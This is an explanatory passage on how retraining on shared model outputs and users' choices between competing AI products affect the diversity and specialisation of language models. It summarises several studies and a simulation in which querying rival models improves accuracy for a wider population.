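Models can improve as they become more alike. Vu and colleagues gave three copies of a small language model different private datasets, two on science and one on school mathematics, and retrained them for 15 generations. When half of each training set came from a pool of all three models' outputs, the models learned about subjects missing from their own data. One model's loss on another model's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model trained for that task. Training only on the pool made performance worse. The experiment assumes that all newly collected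 text is synthetic, so it exaggerates the effect of collecting ordinary web text.

Commercial models may also start out less varied than their number suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. According to research summarised in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), models trained on another model's output inherit and amplify its lack of diversity. Switching between assistants changes little if they make the same suggestions.

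Users' choices between competing products can instead preserve the differences between them. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study people who move towards whichever service works best for them, while each service retrains on its current users. They prove that every stable outcome of this kind is segmented, with each group of people using a single service. Each person may therefore see less variety, even though the products remain different.

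Specialisation can also keep a company from improving its model for people outside its user base. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), users sometimes follow habit and otherwise choose the product with the lowest loss for them. If they follow habit at least half the time, a model can fit its own users perfectly and be arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even when one good model for the whole population exists. The company collects no data from the people its model serves badly, so its log doesn't show that the model needs to improve.

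The proposed remedy is to query rivals' models and train partly on their answers. In a simulation with five companies predicting employment from census data, this raised one company's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, roughly a point below that of a model trained on everyone. Around 50 queries produced most of the gain. But a rival's prediction does not affect whether someone has a job, whereas an autocomplete suggestion partly creates the text it predicts. A company that copied a rival's suggestions could serve more kinds of user, but it would also reinforce any habits those users had picked up from the rival.
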